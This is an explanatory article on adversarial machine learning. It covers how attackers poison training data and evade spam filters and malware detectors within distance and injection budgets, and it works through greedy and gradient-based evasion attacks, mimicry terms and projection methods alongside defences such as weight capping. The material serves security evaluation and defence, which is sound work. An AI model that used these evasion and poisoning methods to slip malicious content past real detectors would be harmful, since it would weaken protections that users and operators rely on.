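# Limits on Adversarial Data Manipulation: Injected Training Samples, Distance Bounds and Valid Inputs

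## What can an attacker of a machine-learning system change, and why assume limits?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that someone is trying to defeat. Spam filters, malware detectors, network monitors and fingerprint readers all face people who profit from their mistakes and supply some of the data they use. These attackers rarely supply all the data or have complete freedom over what they supply. A spammer, for example, can't edit the other mail in a stranger's inbox, and the spammer's own emails must still sell something. Researchers state these limits as explicit assumptions before they test a system, because the results depend on them.

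### A spam filter and two ways to attack it

A spam filter is a *classifier*, a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate mail. A program first turns the email into a *feature vector*, a list of numbers. In the simplest scheme, each position in the list stands for one word of a vocabulary and holds a 1 if the email contains that word and a 0 if it does not. The rule that turns the message into the list is the *feature mapping*, and it discards much of the information in the message. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two messages, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The first is a sales pitch and the second is closer to a warning, but they have the same feature vector because they contain the same words.

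Many filters then simply add up weights. Write xᵢ for the i-th feature and wᵢ for its weight:

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The filter passes a message as legitimate if g(x) is below zero and blocks it otherwise. A learning algorithm sets the weights using *training data*, which are emails with known labels. Engineers then evaluate the filter on *test data*, which are emails not used in training. This evaluation assumes stationarity, meaning that future mail will come from the same distribution as the mail already collected, but attackers deliberately violate this assumption.

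An attacker can change the inputs to a trained model or the data used to train it. *Evasion* means changing an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. A spammer can evade a filter by misspelling a suspicious word or pasting in some innocent chat, without changing the filter itself. *Poisoning* means adding or changing training data so that training produces the model the attacker wants. This is easier than it sounds, since many filters retrain on the mail they receive. If a filter trains on a harmless message about watches as legitimate mail, a sales pitch for watches may get through later.

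Poisoning can also make a spam filter fail to recognise legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter, by adding emails full of ordinary words to its training data, so that those words came to count as signs of spam. When attack emails built from a Usenet word list made up 1% of a training inbox of about 1,000 messages, the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised as legitimate fell from 97% to 47%.

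### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, proposed a standard way to describe attackers. They assume the attacker acts rationally and specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do to the data. Once these are fixed, the best attack is the solution to an optimisation problem, and a designer can simulate it before deploying the system.

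An attacker's goal can be described by the kind of harm and how targeted it is. An integrity violation gets malicious inputs past the classifier, an availability violation shuts legitimate users out, and a privacy violation extracts confidential information. Each can target a few particular samples or be indiscriminate. For example, the word-list attack on SpamBayes is an indiscriminate availability violation, while a spammer who needs one particular advertisement delivered is attempting a targeted integrity violation.

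An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained weights, and any feedback the classifier gives on trial inputs. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, gray-box if the attacker knows some of it, and black-box if the attacker can do little more than send inputs and observe the outputs. They doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the system, since an attack needs some knowledge to work. For example, an attacker who doesn't know that a malware detector watches programs run might add code that never executes, which would not change the detector's output.

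Capability is where the limits sit. Biggio and colleagues divide it into four parts.

The first is influence, which is whether the attacker can change both the training and test data or only the test data. This distinguishes poisoning from evasion.

Attackers also differ in whether they can change the proportion of each class in the data. A spammer who sends extra messages for the filter to train on raises the share of spam, while one who only rewrites spam that would have been sent anyway leaves it unchanged. Some algorithms, such as the widely used naive Bayes, use the share of each class directly in their predictions, so changing it can affect the results regardless of what the messages contain.

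The third part is how many samples the attacker controls, and in which classes. Outsiders can usually create only malicious samples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) applies this limit to filters like SpamBayes, which are used by individuals and small organisations. These users have no reason to mislabel their own mail, and it is hard to trick them into marking spam as legitimate. It is much easier to trick them into marking an odd but harmless message as spam. The paper therefore sets aside attacks that need spam labelled as legitimate and studies attacks whose messages would be labelled as spam.

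Finally, an attacker may be able to change only some features, and only to a limited extent. The sender of an email controls all of its text, but cannot fully control its route or arrival time, and has no control over the information that mail relays add. Features may also depend on one another, so that changing one changes others. Some changes would also make the sample useless to the attacker.

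An experiment on identity checks shows how much can depend on this fourth part. Biggio and colleagues tested a system that combines a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher, and let each impostor fake only one of the two traits. At a setting where the system normally accepted one impostor in 1,000, it accepted 10% of those with a perfect copy of the right face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the right fingerprint. The simulation gave each fake exactly the score of the genuine trait, which the researchers concede may be too pessimistic.

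### Why an evaluation needs limits

Without limits, an attacker facing the weighted-sum filter above would include every word with a negative weight and remove every word with a positive one. This gives the lowest score any email can have, so the filter would pass the email if it passes any at all. A more sophisticated classifier would not help, because the attacker could submit an exact copy of a legitimate email, and as Biggio and Roli point out, no learning algorithm can separate two samples with identical features. Every classifier would fail completely, so the test could not rank them. It would also no longer measure an attack, because the spammer would be sending a legitimate email instead of spam.

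Similarly, Barreno and colleagues remark that if the attacker controls all the training data, it is hard to see how the system could learn anything useful. Controlling far less of it can still cause serious trouble. They cite a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li about learners that must, with high probability, reach an error rate of at most ε. An attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training examples can, in general, prevent this. For a target error of 5%, that fraction is about 4.8%.

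A limit in the wrong place also spoils the result. If a designer tests a filter against spammers who may change only two words, but real spammers can change fifty, the filter may look safe and be useless. Too loose a limit is also a mistake, because defences against worst-case attacks generally make a classifier somewhat worse on average, and guarding against impossible attackers brings no benefit in return.

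Researchers give different advice on how strong an attacker to assume. Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker, as is common practice in computer security. Huang and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, insist that researchers justify each restriction on the attacker for the domain at hand, and warn that assuming an attacker who knows everything makes the model too pessimistic. The two positions are compatible, but only for someone who already has a rough idea of what a realistic attacker can do. Often that idea is only a judgement. When Biggio and colleagues tested poisoning, they let the attacker control up to half of the training data, because they considered control of the majority unrealistic. That limit is sensible enough, but it is not a measurement of what attackers manage in practice.

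### Three kinds of limit

Huang and colleagues distinguish two basic ways to restrict an attacker. In their insertion model, the attacker can add only a small number of samples but can put anything in them. In their alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the samples, but each only to a limited degree. Spam fits the insertion model because anyone can write whatever email they like, so what matters is how many emails the attack takes. Network traffic fits the alteration model when each data point records the total traffic on a set of links during one slice of time. An attacker cannot insert a new slice, and every slice already includes other people's traffic, so the attacker can only shift the totals somewhat.

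The insertion model limits the attacker to an *injection budget*, the maximum number or fraction of training samples they may add. The maximum fraction is written p_max. If the attacker adds m samples to a clean training set of n, the injected fraction is m/(n+m), so adding 10 bad emails to 990 clean ones gives 1%.

The usual limit on evasion is the *distance bound*, d_max, which is part of the alteration model. It is the greatest distance allowed in feature space between an original test input x and its changed version x′, so d(x, x′) ≤ d_max. For the word-list filter, the distance can simply be the number of words added or removed.

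A changed object must also still be of use to the attacker, and neither of these numbers captures this *validity requirement*. Malware has to run and an advertisement has to make sense. The requirement applies to the real object and may not show up in the feature vector. Changing only the few words that name the product can turn a spam message into gibberish while keeping it within a small distance of the original. A spammer can also rewrite the whole pitch in different words, which can put the message far outside any plausible bound but leave it effective.

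The changed inputs that satisfy the distance bound and all the other constraints make up the *feasible set*. Biggio and Roli formulate the attacker's problem as a search through such a set for the input that best serves the attacker's goal. The limits on the attacker appear only in the definition of the set, so an error in that definition carries over to the answer.

### From a spammer's costs to a general model

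Biggio and Roli date the field to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004), which drew its limits on the attacker from economics. It treated spam filtering as a game in which every change to a message costs the spammer something. The spammer stops editing when the cost exceeds the gain from getting through, or earlier if further changes would keep the message from helping to sell the product. In the experiments, a delivered spam was worth 20 units and each changed word cost one, which allowed 20 changes.

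On a mailing-list collection with 481 spam messages, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. In another version of the experiment, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, to keep the meaning, and the filter missed 408. The two versions also represented the text differently, so the synonym rule may not explain the whole gap. A filter designed to anticipate the spammer missed 93 in the first version and 164 in the second. But it was given the spammer's exact costs, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

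Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to a different assumption, that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Their spammer could only send trial messages and see which ones the filter blocked. They measured a message's distance from the ideal spam, the version that would sell best, as a weighted sum of the changes to its features, or in the simplest case a count of changed words. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set both to block 10% of legitimate mail. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the spammer needed a median of 23 changes to get past the naive Bayes filter and 10 to get past the other, a maximum entropy model. Finding these changes took a median of 261,000 and 119,000 trial messages respectively, which the count of changed words does not include. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer with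 knowledge of the domain could succeed with far fewer trial messages.

In 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published the first version of their general taxonomy of attacks in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* The 2010 version sorts attacks into eight classes along three axes: whether they influence training, whether they violate integrity or availability, and whether they are targeted or indiscriminate. Biggio and colleagues adopted these axes and added a more detailed account of the attacker's capability.

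The spam work predates the 2014 finding that barely visible changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the field began with that finding, as many later papers say. The US standards agency NIST (2025) still uses the same scheme, arranging its taxonomy by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD, the taxonomy now extends to generative AI, with categories such as prompt injection and the security of AI agents.

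### How to read a security evaluation curve

Nobody knows a real attacker's budget exactly, so it makes more sense to test a classifier at a range of budgets than at one. A *security evaluation curve* plots the classifier's performance against the attacker's budget, such as the number of changed words or the fraction of injected samples. The tester measures performance at each budget against the best attack they can find within it. At zero budget, the curve gives the result of an ordinary test. At larger budgets, the important questions are how fast performance falls and whether it falls at budgets a real attacker could have.

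Two classifiers can perform equally well on unmodified data but differently as soon as an attacker changes one feature. For example, suppose two weighted-sum filters look for the same five suspicious words, both with w₀ = −2. Filter A gives one word a weight of 5 and each of the other four a weight of 0.25. Filter B gives all five words a weight of 1.2. Both filters give a spam message with all five words a score of 4 and a message with none of them a score of −2, so a test on these messages would not distinguish the filters. Against Filter A, a spammer who disguises the heaviest word lowers the score to −1, and the message gets through. Against Filter B, the spammer has to disguise four words, because disguising three still leaves a score of 0.4.

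Lowd and Meek give much the same explanation for the difference between their two filters: the maximum entropy model had more features with large weights, and an attacker needed fewer changes to evade it. Biggio and colleagues found the same pattern in eight spam filters that performed almost equally well without an attack but very differently under one. The ranking of two models can also change as an attack gets stronger, so comparing them only on clean data or under weak attacks can lead to the wrong choice. In Biggio and colleagues' test of a network intrusion detector, the setting that did slightly better on clean data did worse once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training samples.

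The curve still depends on assumptions because it varies one limit and holds the rest of the attacker model fixed, including what the attacker knows and which features they can change. It also depends on the attack used, since a stronger attack within the same budget would push the curve lower. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 case in which Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious PDF files they tested against a nonlinear detector. Šrndić and Laskov took this as a sign of surprising robustness, but when they later tried an attack designed for nonlinear models, they found that such detectors were vulnerable.

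## How does a maximum distance define which test changes are allowed?

A spammer who may change ten words in an email still has an enormous number of possible emails to choose from, and needs the one that does best against the filter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wrote this choice as an optimisation problem, and later studies of spam and malware detectors use it with small variations:

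minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

As before, x and x′ are the original and changed feature vectors, and a score g below zero means "legitimate".

Any score below zero gets the sample through, but an attacker has two reasons to look for the lowest score. Biggio, Corona and colleagues argue that the filter's owner could stop samples that barely pass by moving the threshold slightly. Attackers are also often unsure of g, and one who can't see the real filter may train a copy, called a surrogate, on similar data and attack that. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* that a sample that only just fools the surrogate will rarely fool the original.

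The attacker can instead minimise d(x, x′) subject to g(x′) < 0. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who wanted to stay close to the ideal spam, was solving this version. An attacker who knows g exactly can evade within the distance limit whenever d_max exceeds the smallest distance at which evasion is possible, so the two versions agree on who can evade. Zhang and colleagues average that smallest distance over all malicious samples to get a single measure of security, the "hardness of evasion". Biggio and Roli accept smallest distances as a way to study how sensitive a classifier is, but they call it a misconception that attacks should change as little as possible. For example, a spammer who can change fifty words without harming the message has no reason to change only twelve.

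### From a distance to a feasible set

On its own, the distance bound limits the changed sample to a ball around the original. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the size of the largest single change. With two features, the ball is a diamond for ℓ1, a circle for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞. The count of changed words used earlier is an ℓ1 distance.

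*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) associates ℓ1 with attackers who change a few features a lot and ℓ2 with attackers who change many features slightly. In an image, an ℓ1 attack leaves scattered specks and an ℓ2 attack leaves a faint blur. The optimisation problem doesn't determine which distance fits a real attacker or how large d_max should be.

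A ball also contains vectors that no real object could have, such as an image with a pixel brighter than white. The usual remedy is a *box constraint*, which sets a lowest and highest allowed value for every feature: x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub. If both limits equal a feature's original value, the attacker can't change that feature. Biggio and Roli mention using this to keep the background of a photograph fixed, so that the attack alters only the object in it.

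The box can also make a feature one-way. Some detectors of malicious PDF files count how often certain structural keywords occur in the file. Removing an embedded object, and its keywords with it, tends to corrupt the file, but adding new objects is easy. Biggio, Corona and colleagues therefore set each feature's lower limit to its original value, so that the counts could only rise. Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware*, did the same for Flash files and wrote the whole feasible set in one line:

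‖x′ − x‖₁ ≤ k and x ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

The first part limits the total number of additions to k, and the second allows only additions, up to a ceiling for each feature. The detector used 50 features with a ceiling of 10 each, so no file could receive more than 500 additions, and raising k above 500 would not have allowed the attacker any further changes.

A box limits each feature separately, so it can't account for one added object raising several counts together. Biggio, Corona and colleagues note that this can happen in PDF files.

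### A filter with six words

For example, a spam filter might have a bias w₀ of −1.0 and a vocabulary of six words. The words "free" (+2.0), "prize" (+1.5) and "click" (+0.8) raise a message's spam score, while "meeting" (−1.8), "regards" (−1.1) and "agenda" (−0.6) lower it. A spam message that contains the first three words and none of the others scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 3.3, and the filter blocks it.

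Six words give 64 possible feature vectors. With d_max = 2, the spammer can reach 22 of them: the original, 6 vectors with one change and 15 with two. If the spammer can add words but not remove or disguise any, only 7 of those 22 are left.

The spammer doesn't need to try them all, because the score is a sum and each change lowers it by the size of that word's weight, whatever else changes. Biggio, Fumera and Roli therefore use a greedy method. They rank the words by the size of their weights and go down the list, removing each suspicious word that is present and adding each innocent word that is absent, until they reach the maximum number of changes.

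If the spammer can edit freely, two changes are enough. Removing "free" lowers the score to 1.3, and adding "meeting" then lowers it to −0.5. If the spammer can only add words, it takes three additions, which lower the score to 1.5, then 0.4, then −0.2.

Suppose the filter's designer had left "agenda" out of the vocabulary. Adding it to the email would not change the score. A spammer who can only add words could lower the score to 0.4 but no further, however large d_max is.

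| Changes allowed (d_max) | Lowest score, any edits | Lowest score, additions only | Lowest score, additions only, no "agenda" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −3.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

In the last column, the box stops the attack, so the distance bound no longer matters. This is easy to check for a linear filter, because evasion is impossible at any distance if all the drops in score that the box permits add up to less than the starting score.

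Attack algorithms have to handle this case too. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) repeatedly looks for the nearest point on a flat decision boundary that is inside the box. If the box doesn't reach the boundary, the attack moves to the corner of the box closest to the boundary. In the example, that corner is the email with both "meeting" and "regards" added.

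A designer can deliberately choose features that an attacker can only increase. Zhang and colleagues selected features for a PDF detector by accuracy and by how hard the detector would be to evade, which they estimated by simulating attacks on each candidate set. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords and remove none. Their method mostly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files than in legitimate ones, and an attacker who can't lower those counts has trouble imitating a legitimate file. In most cases the detector was harder to evade than one built with ordinary feature selection, with no significant loss of accuracy on unmodified files. However, the results varied a lot between runs, and few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the detector exactly.

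### The largest drop against a linear classifier

The greedy method gives the answer for one sample at a time. For a linear classifier, there is also a general formula for how far the score can fall within a ball. Write δ = x′ − x for the change and w for the list of weights. Then

g(x′) = g(x) + w·δ, where w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ

If we ignore the box for now, the attacker wants to make w·δ as negative as possible while keeping the size of δ within d_max.

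Under an ℓ1 bound, each unit of change to feature i lowers the score by at most |wᵢ|, so the total drop is at most d_max · max|wᵢ|. The attacker achieves this maximum by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, by the full d_max.

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the attacker can change every feature by up to d_max at once. Moving each feature by d_max against the sign of its weight lowers a linear classifier's score by d_max · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

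In the ℓ2 case, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when δ points in the opposite direction to w, so the largest drop is d_max · ‖w‖₂.

These are all cases of Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm with index q is the *dual norm* of the one with index p. So under an ℓp bound,

lowest score in the ball = g(x) − d_max · ‖w‖_q

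and the attacker can evade if d_max is greater than g(x)/‖w‖_q. For ℓ2, Zhang and colleagues give the nearest point on the decision boundary explicitly: x′ = x − g(x)w/‖w‖₂².

In the six-word filter, the largest weight is 2.0, so an ℓ1 attacker needs a d_max above 3.3/2.0 = 1.65. This correctly rules out evasion by changing a single word. The corresponding thresholds are about 0.96 for ℓ2 and 0.42 for ℓ∞. A smaller threshold doesn't mean less work for the attacker, since an ℓ∞ bound of 0.42 lets all six features change by 0.42 at once. Changes of 0.42 are also impossible in a real email, which can't contain a fraction of a word.

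With the box back in place, the formula gives only an upper limit on the drop. For two word changes it gives 4.0, but the spammer can achieve only 3.8, because "free" can be removed only once and the next-best change is worth 1.8. The gap is wider if the spammer can only add words. Three additions lower the score by 3.5, while the formula gives 6.0.

### What the weights do to security

The ℓ1 case suggests keeping the largest weight small as a defence. Demontis, Melis and colleagues tested this in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) on Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to leave as wide a gap as possible between the two classes. The researchers trained one version as usual and another with a cap on every weight. Each training set had 30,000 apps, each with 10,000 features valued 0 or 1. The simulated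 attacker knew the weights and used the greedy method, but could not remove features found in an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions.

With both detectors set to flag 1% of harmless apps, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features, and the capped detector's fell to 60% after fifteen. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in the capped one, so a single change could do five times as much damage to the ordinary detector. The paper describes the gain in security as about tenfold, although fifteen changes against two is 7.5 times. The capped detector caught slightly less malware without an attack.

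Demontis, Russu and colleagues connect the idea to an earlier theorem about training on noisy data. Under mild conditions, training an SVM to withstand worst-case noise bounded in one norm is equivalent to penalising its weights in the dual norm. When the bound limits how many features an attacker can change, the matching penalty is on the largest weight. In their spam and PDF tests, the SVM with this penalty lost performance most slowly. However, its weights are rarely zero, so it needs more memory and computation than a detector that ignores most features, which matters on a phone.

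Evenly spread weights are not a reliable sign of security by themselves. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on different samples of spam data and found almost no correlation between a measure of evenness and the average number of changes needed to evade each classifier. They suggest this is because evenness does not account for the data. The formula above supports this, since the distance an attacker needs depends on the sample's starting score, g(x), as well as on the weights. It also matters which changes are available. If an attacker can only add features, the size of the positive weights does not limit the attack, because the attacker cannot remove those features. The Android result may still be compatible with this one, because its training method deliberately produced very different weights.

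### The TREC 2007 spam test

Biggio, Fumera and Roli used the greedy attack to compare the eight spam filters mentioned earlier, which were almost equally accurate on ordinary mail but declined at very different rates under attack. Their data came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They trained the filters on the first 10,000 emails to arrive and tested them on the next 10,000. This matches real use more closely than a random split, since a filter has to judge mail that arrives after its training.

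Each of the eight filters used either a linear SVM or logistic regression, with a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knew every weight and could add or disguise up to a fixed number of words in each test message. The researchers measured how much spam each filter caught at settings that blocked no more than 10% of legitimate mail.

Detection fell to zero once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every budget.

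All of the test spam gets through when 30 to 50 changes are allowed, so a typical message needs fewer. Lowd and Meek's medians of 23 and 10 are in the same general range, though they came from other filters and other mail. A smaller vocabulary may also make evasion easier. In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues on TREC 2007 mail, with filters that used between 100 and 400 words, 20 changes could be enough to evade the filter almost every time, even for a spammer who knew which words the filter used but had only a surrogate trained on 500 emails.

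Both groups changed the feature vectors directly and did not rewrite any emails, so the results don't show whether emails with those changes would still work as spam.

### Gradient descent and projection

Ranking the features works because a linear classifier responds to each change in the same way every time. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the sample. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attack such classifiers with gradient descent. The gradient of g lists how steeply the score rises with each feature, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the score fastest. Their attack starts from the original sample and repeats these steps:

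1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
2. Take a step of fixed length in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is outside the feasible set, move it back to the edge. This is the *projection*.
4. Stop when the steps no longer bring a worthwhile improvement.

Word features and keyword counts take only whole-number values, so an ordinary gradient step would usually produce a vector that no file could have. The attack instead moves to the neighbouring allowed vector whose change best matches the gradient direction.

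Projection normally means moving to the nearest allowed point. This is simple for a box alone, where each feature moves back to the nearest end of its range, and for an ℓ2 ball alone, where the whole change shrinks until its length is d_max. It is harder when both apply. Early attacks projected onto the ball and then onto the box. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that this gives the nearest allowed point for ℓ∞, where the ball is itself a box. For ℓ2, the result is always allowed but generally isn't the nearest allowed point.

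The same shortcut can waste much of an ℓ1 budget. Suppose two features that range from 0 to 1 start at 0.8 and 0.2, the ℓ1 bound is 1, and a gradient step would raise them by 1.0 and 0.6. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball takes 0.3 off each increase, which leaves 0.7 and 0.3. The first feature can only rise by 0.2, so the box cuts its increase to 0.2. The final increases are 0.2 and 0.3, which use half of the budget. The nearest allowed point has increases of 0.2 and 0.6, so the shortcut halves the change to the second feature.

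*Mind the box* (2021) shows that this shortcut effectively keeps the attack from reaching part of the feasible set. It gives an exact projection that is fast even with many features (the time grows as n log n for n features), and using it strengthened nearly all the attacks tested on image classifiers. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) computes an exact projection by shrinking every proposed change by the same amount and then clipping it to its range. If clipping alone satisfies the ℓ1 bound, as in the example, no shrinking is needed. A tester who uses the shortcut may report that a classifier withstands a budget of 1 when the attack has used only half of it.

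### A pull towards legitimate samples

Even with an exact projection, gradient descent can fail. It may get stuck at a point where every small step raises the score, although a lower score exists elsewhere in the feasible set. Some classifiers also have flat regions where the gradient is almost zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

Training does little to determine the score in regions where the training data had no samples, so a surrogate may give a low score there while the real classifier gives a high one.

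Biggio, Corona and colleagues dealt with these problems by adding a term that rewards similarity to legitimate samples. If z₁, …, zₙ are legitimate samples that the attacker has collected, the new objective is

minimise g(x′) − (λ/n) · [k(x′, z₁) + … + k(x′, zₙ)]

under the same constraints as before. The function k(x′, z) = exp(−d(x′, z)/h) is close to 1 when x′ is near z and fades to zero as the distance grows, at a rate set by h. The sum is large where legitimate samples are dense, which is why this is called a density term, or a "mimicry" term. The number λ sets the strength of the pull, and λ = 0 gives back the original problem.

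One example used a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the density term, the attack quickly turned a 3 into an image that the SVM classified as a 7 but that looked only faintly like one. With the term, the score fell more slowly and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. The density term makes the attack's route less direct, so the attack may need more changes to reach the same score.

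Zhang and colleagues later found a simpler way to avoid getting stuck. They run the descent twice, once from the original malicious sample and once from the nearest legitimate one, and keep the better result. Maiorca and colleagues also use two starting points, which they say let them drop the complicated density term.

### The 2013 PDF test

Biggio, Corona and colleagues ran their main experiment on 500 malicious PDF files from a public malware collection and 500 harmless ones from the web. They split the files at random into equal training and test sets, did this five times and averaged the results. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, with each count capped at 100. The attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in total. Each detector's threshold allowed it to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

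The attack almost always evaded the linear SVM after 5 to 10 added keywords. Consistent with the ℓ1 result, it kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. It would have switched to another keyword only when the count reached its ceiling. Changing the SVM's main training setting made no difference.

A nonlinear SVM was harder to evade, and a small neural network seemed much more robust than either SVM. But the network's score was nearly flat over large regions, and for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps without evading detection. When the researchers added the density term, evasion became much more successful against the neural network, and also against the nonlinear SVM. The feasible set was the same in both runs, so much of the network's apparent robustness came from the search failing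 to find evasions within that set. The density term made the attack less effective against the linear SVM, which had no flat regions.

The attacker did not need to know the detector exactly. The attack without the density term succeeded only slightly less often when it used a surrogate trained on 100 files that the real detector had labelled. The test was small by current standards. The attack worked on keyword counts, but the researchers argued that PDF files with the required counts would be easy to produce.

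Maiorca and colleagues later found that a better classifier gave only limited protection in this setting. They tested their Flash detector on 6,635 files, 2,209 of them malicious, with thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless files. After 100 additions, the attack completely evaded every SVM version. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still caught 40% of the attacked files. However, the researchers had designed those attacks against an SVM, and they warned that an attack better suited to random forests might be more effective.

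Retraining the detectors on attacked samples brought little improvement, and attacks on the retrained SVM produced feature vectors that were even closer to those of harmless files. The researchers attributed this to the features, none of which was much more common in malware than in harmless files. An attacker could therefore make a malicious file's feature vector resemble that of a harmless file through additions alone, and the detector would need additional features to catch it.

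## Where should the distance measure and its limit come from?

In the evasion problem from the previous section, the tester must choose both the distance d and the limit d_max. Researchers have tried to justify their choices by what people can see, how much money or effort a change requires of the attacker, and what attackers do in practice.

### What the four distances count

Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.3, darkens the second by 0.4 and leaves the other two alone. The ℓ1 distance is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the ℓ2 distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4. A fourth distance, ℓ0, counts the features that changed, here 2.

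A second attacker brightens all four pixels by 0.2. Which attacker made the smaller change depends on the distance:

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, −0.4, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For features that are only ever 0 or 1, such as the presence of a word, ℓ0 and ℓ1 are the same number.

Choosing a distance means assuming which changes take the attacker more effort. Under ℓ0, effort depends only on how many features the attacker changes, however large each change is, which is a fair description of someone disguising words one by one. Under ℓ1, each unit of change takes the same effort in every feature, so adding ten keywords to a PDF file takes ten times as much effort as adding one. The ℓ2 distance squares each change before adding, so one large change takes more effort than many small ones with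 the same total. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change every feature at once by any amount up to the limit without extra effort, but can't change any feature by more than that.

An ℓ∞ limit seems unrealistic for spammers. It makes more sense for images, because a program can alter every pixel as easily as one. The attacker's effort therefore hardly matters for images, and the usual reason for a limit is that somebody might look at the picture and notice the changes.

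### Limits based on human perception

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8, or about 3% of the full range. This limit became a convention after Madry and colleagues used it in 2017 to train and test classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by how well they withstand attacks, uses the same limit. Changes this small are usually hard to see, but the exact number seems to come from habit rather than a measurement of human vision.

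A distance limit meant to approximate human perception should include images that look like the original and exclude images that don't. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that the usual distances meet neither requirement.

Slightly rotating or shifting a picture is enough to break the first condition. In two examples that Sharif and colleagues measured, the altered thumbnails still looked much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and at least one had changed by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Altering colours or textures can have a similar effect. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes a study in which people chose between original and attacked images, so 50% would mean no preference. When the researchers let an ordinary pixel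 attack make much larger changes, the share choosing the attacked image fell from 49.7% to 33.2%. Larger changes made no significant difference to that share when the attacks altered colour or texture.

To test the second condition, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label small images. Some participants saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool only a neural network, and some saw images altered to mislead people as well. For the ℓ0 test, the researchers made the images meant to mislead people by hand in a photo editor, changing an average of 4.5% of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits. The other two tests used CIFAR-10 thumbnails and automated attacks.

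| Distance and size of change | Correct labels, unaltered | Correct labels, altered to fool the network | Correct labels, altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 4.5–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The same distance can therefore allow both a change that people barely notice and one that makes them see a different object. The study provides weaker evidence about 8/255, because its ℓ∞ limit was about three times as large. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might make it impossible to fool people, though it might also stop ordinary attacks from working. They chose the ℓ2 limit of 6 by trial, because they found no evidence in earlier work of how large an ℓ2 change could be before people noticed. They also measured whether people named the right object, and an attacker can pass that test more easily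 than a test of whether people noticed anything odd.

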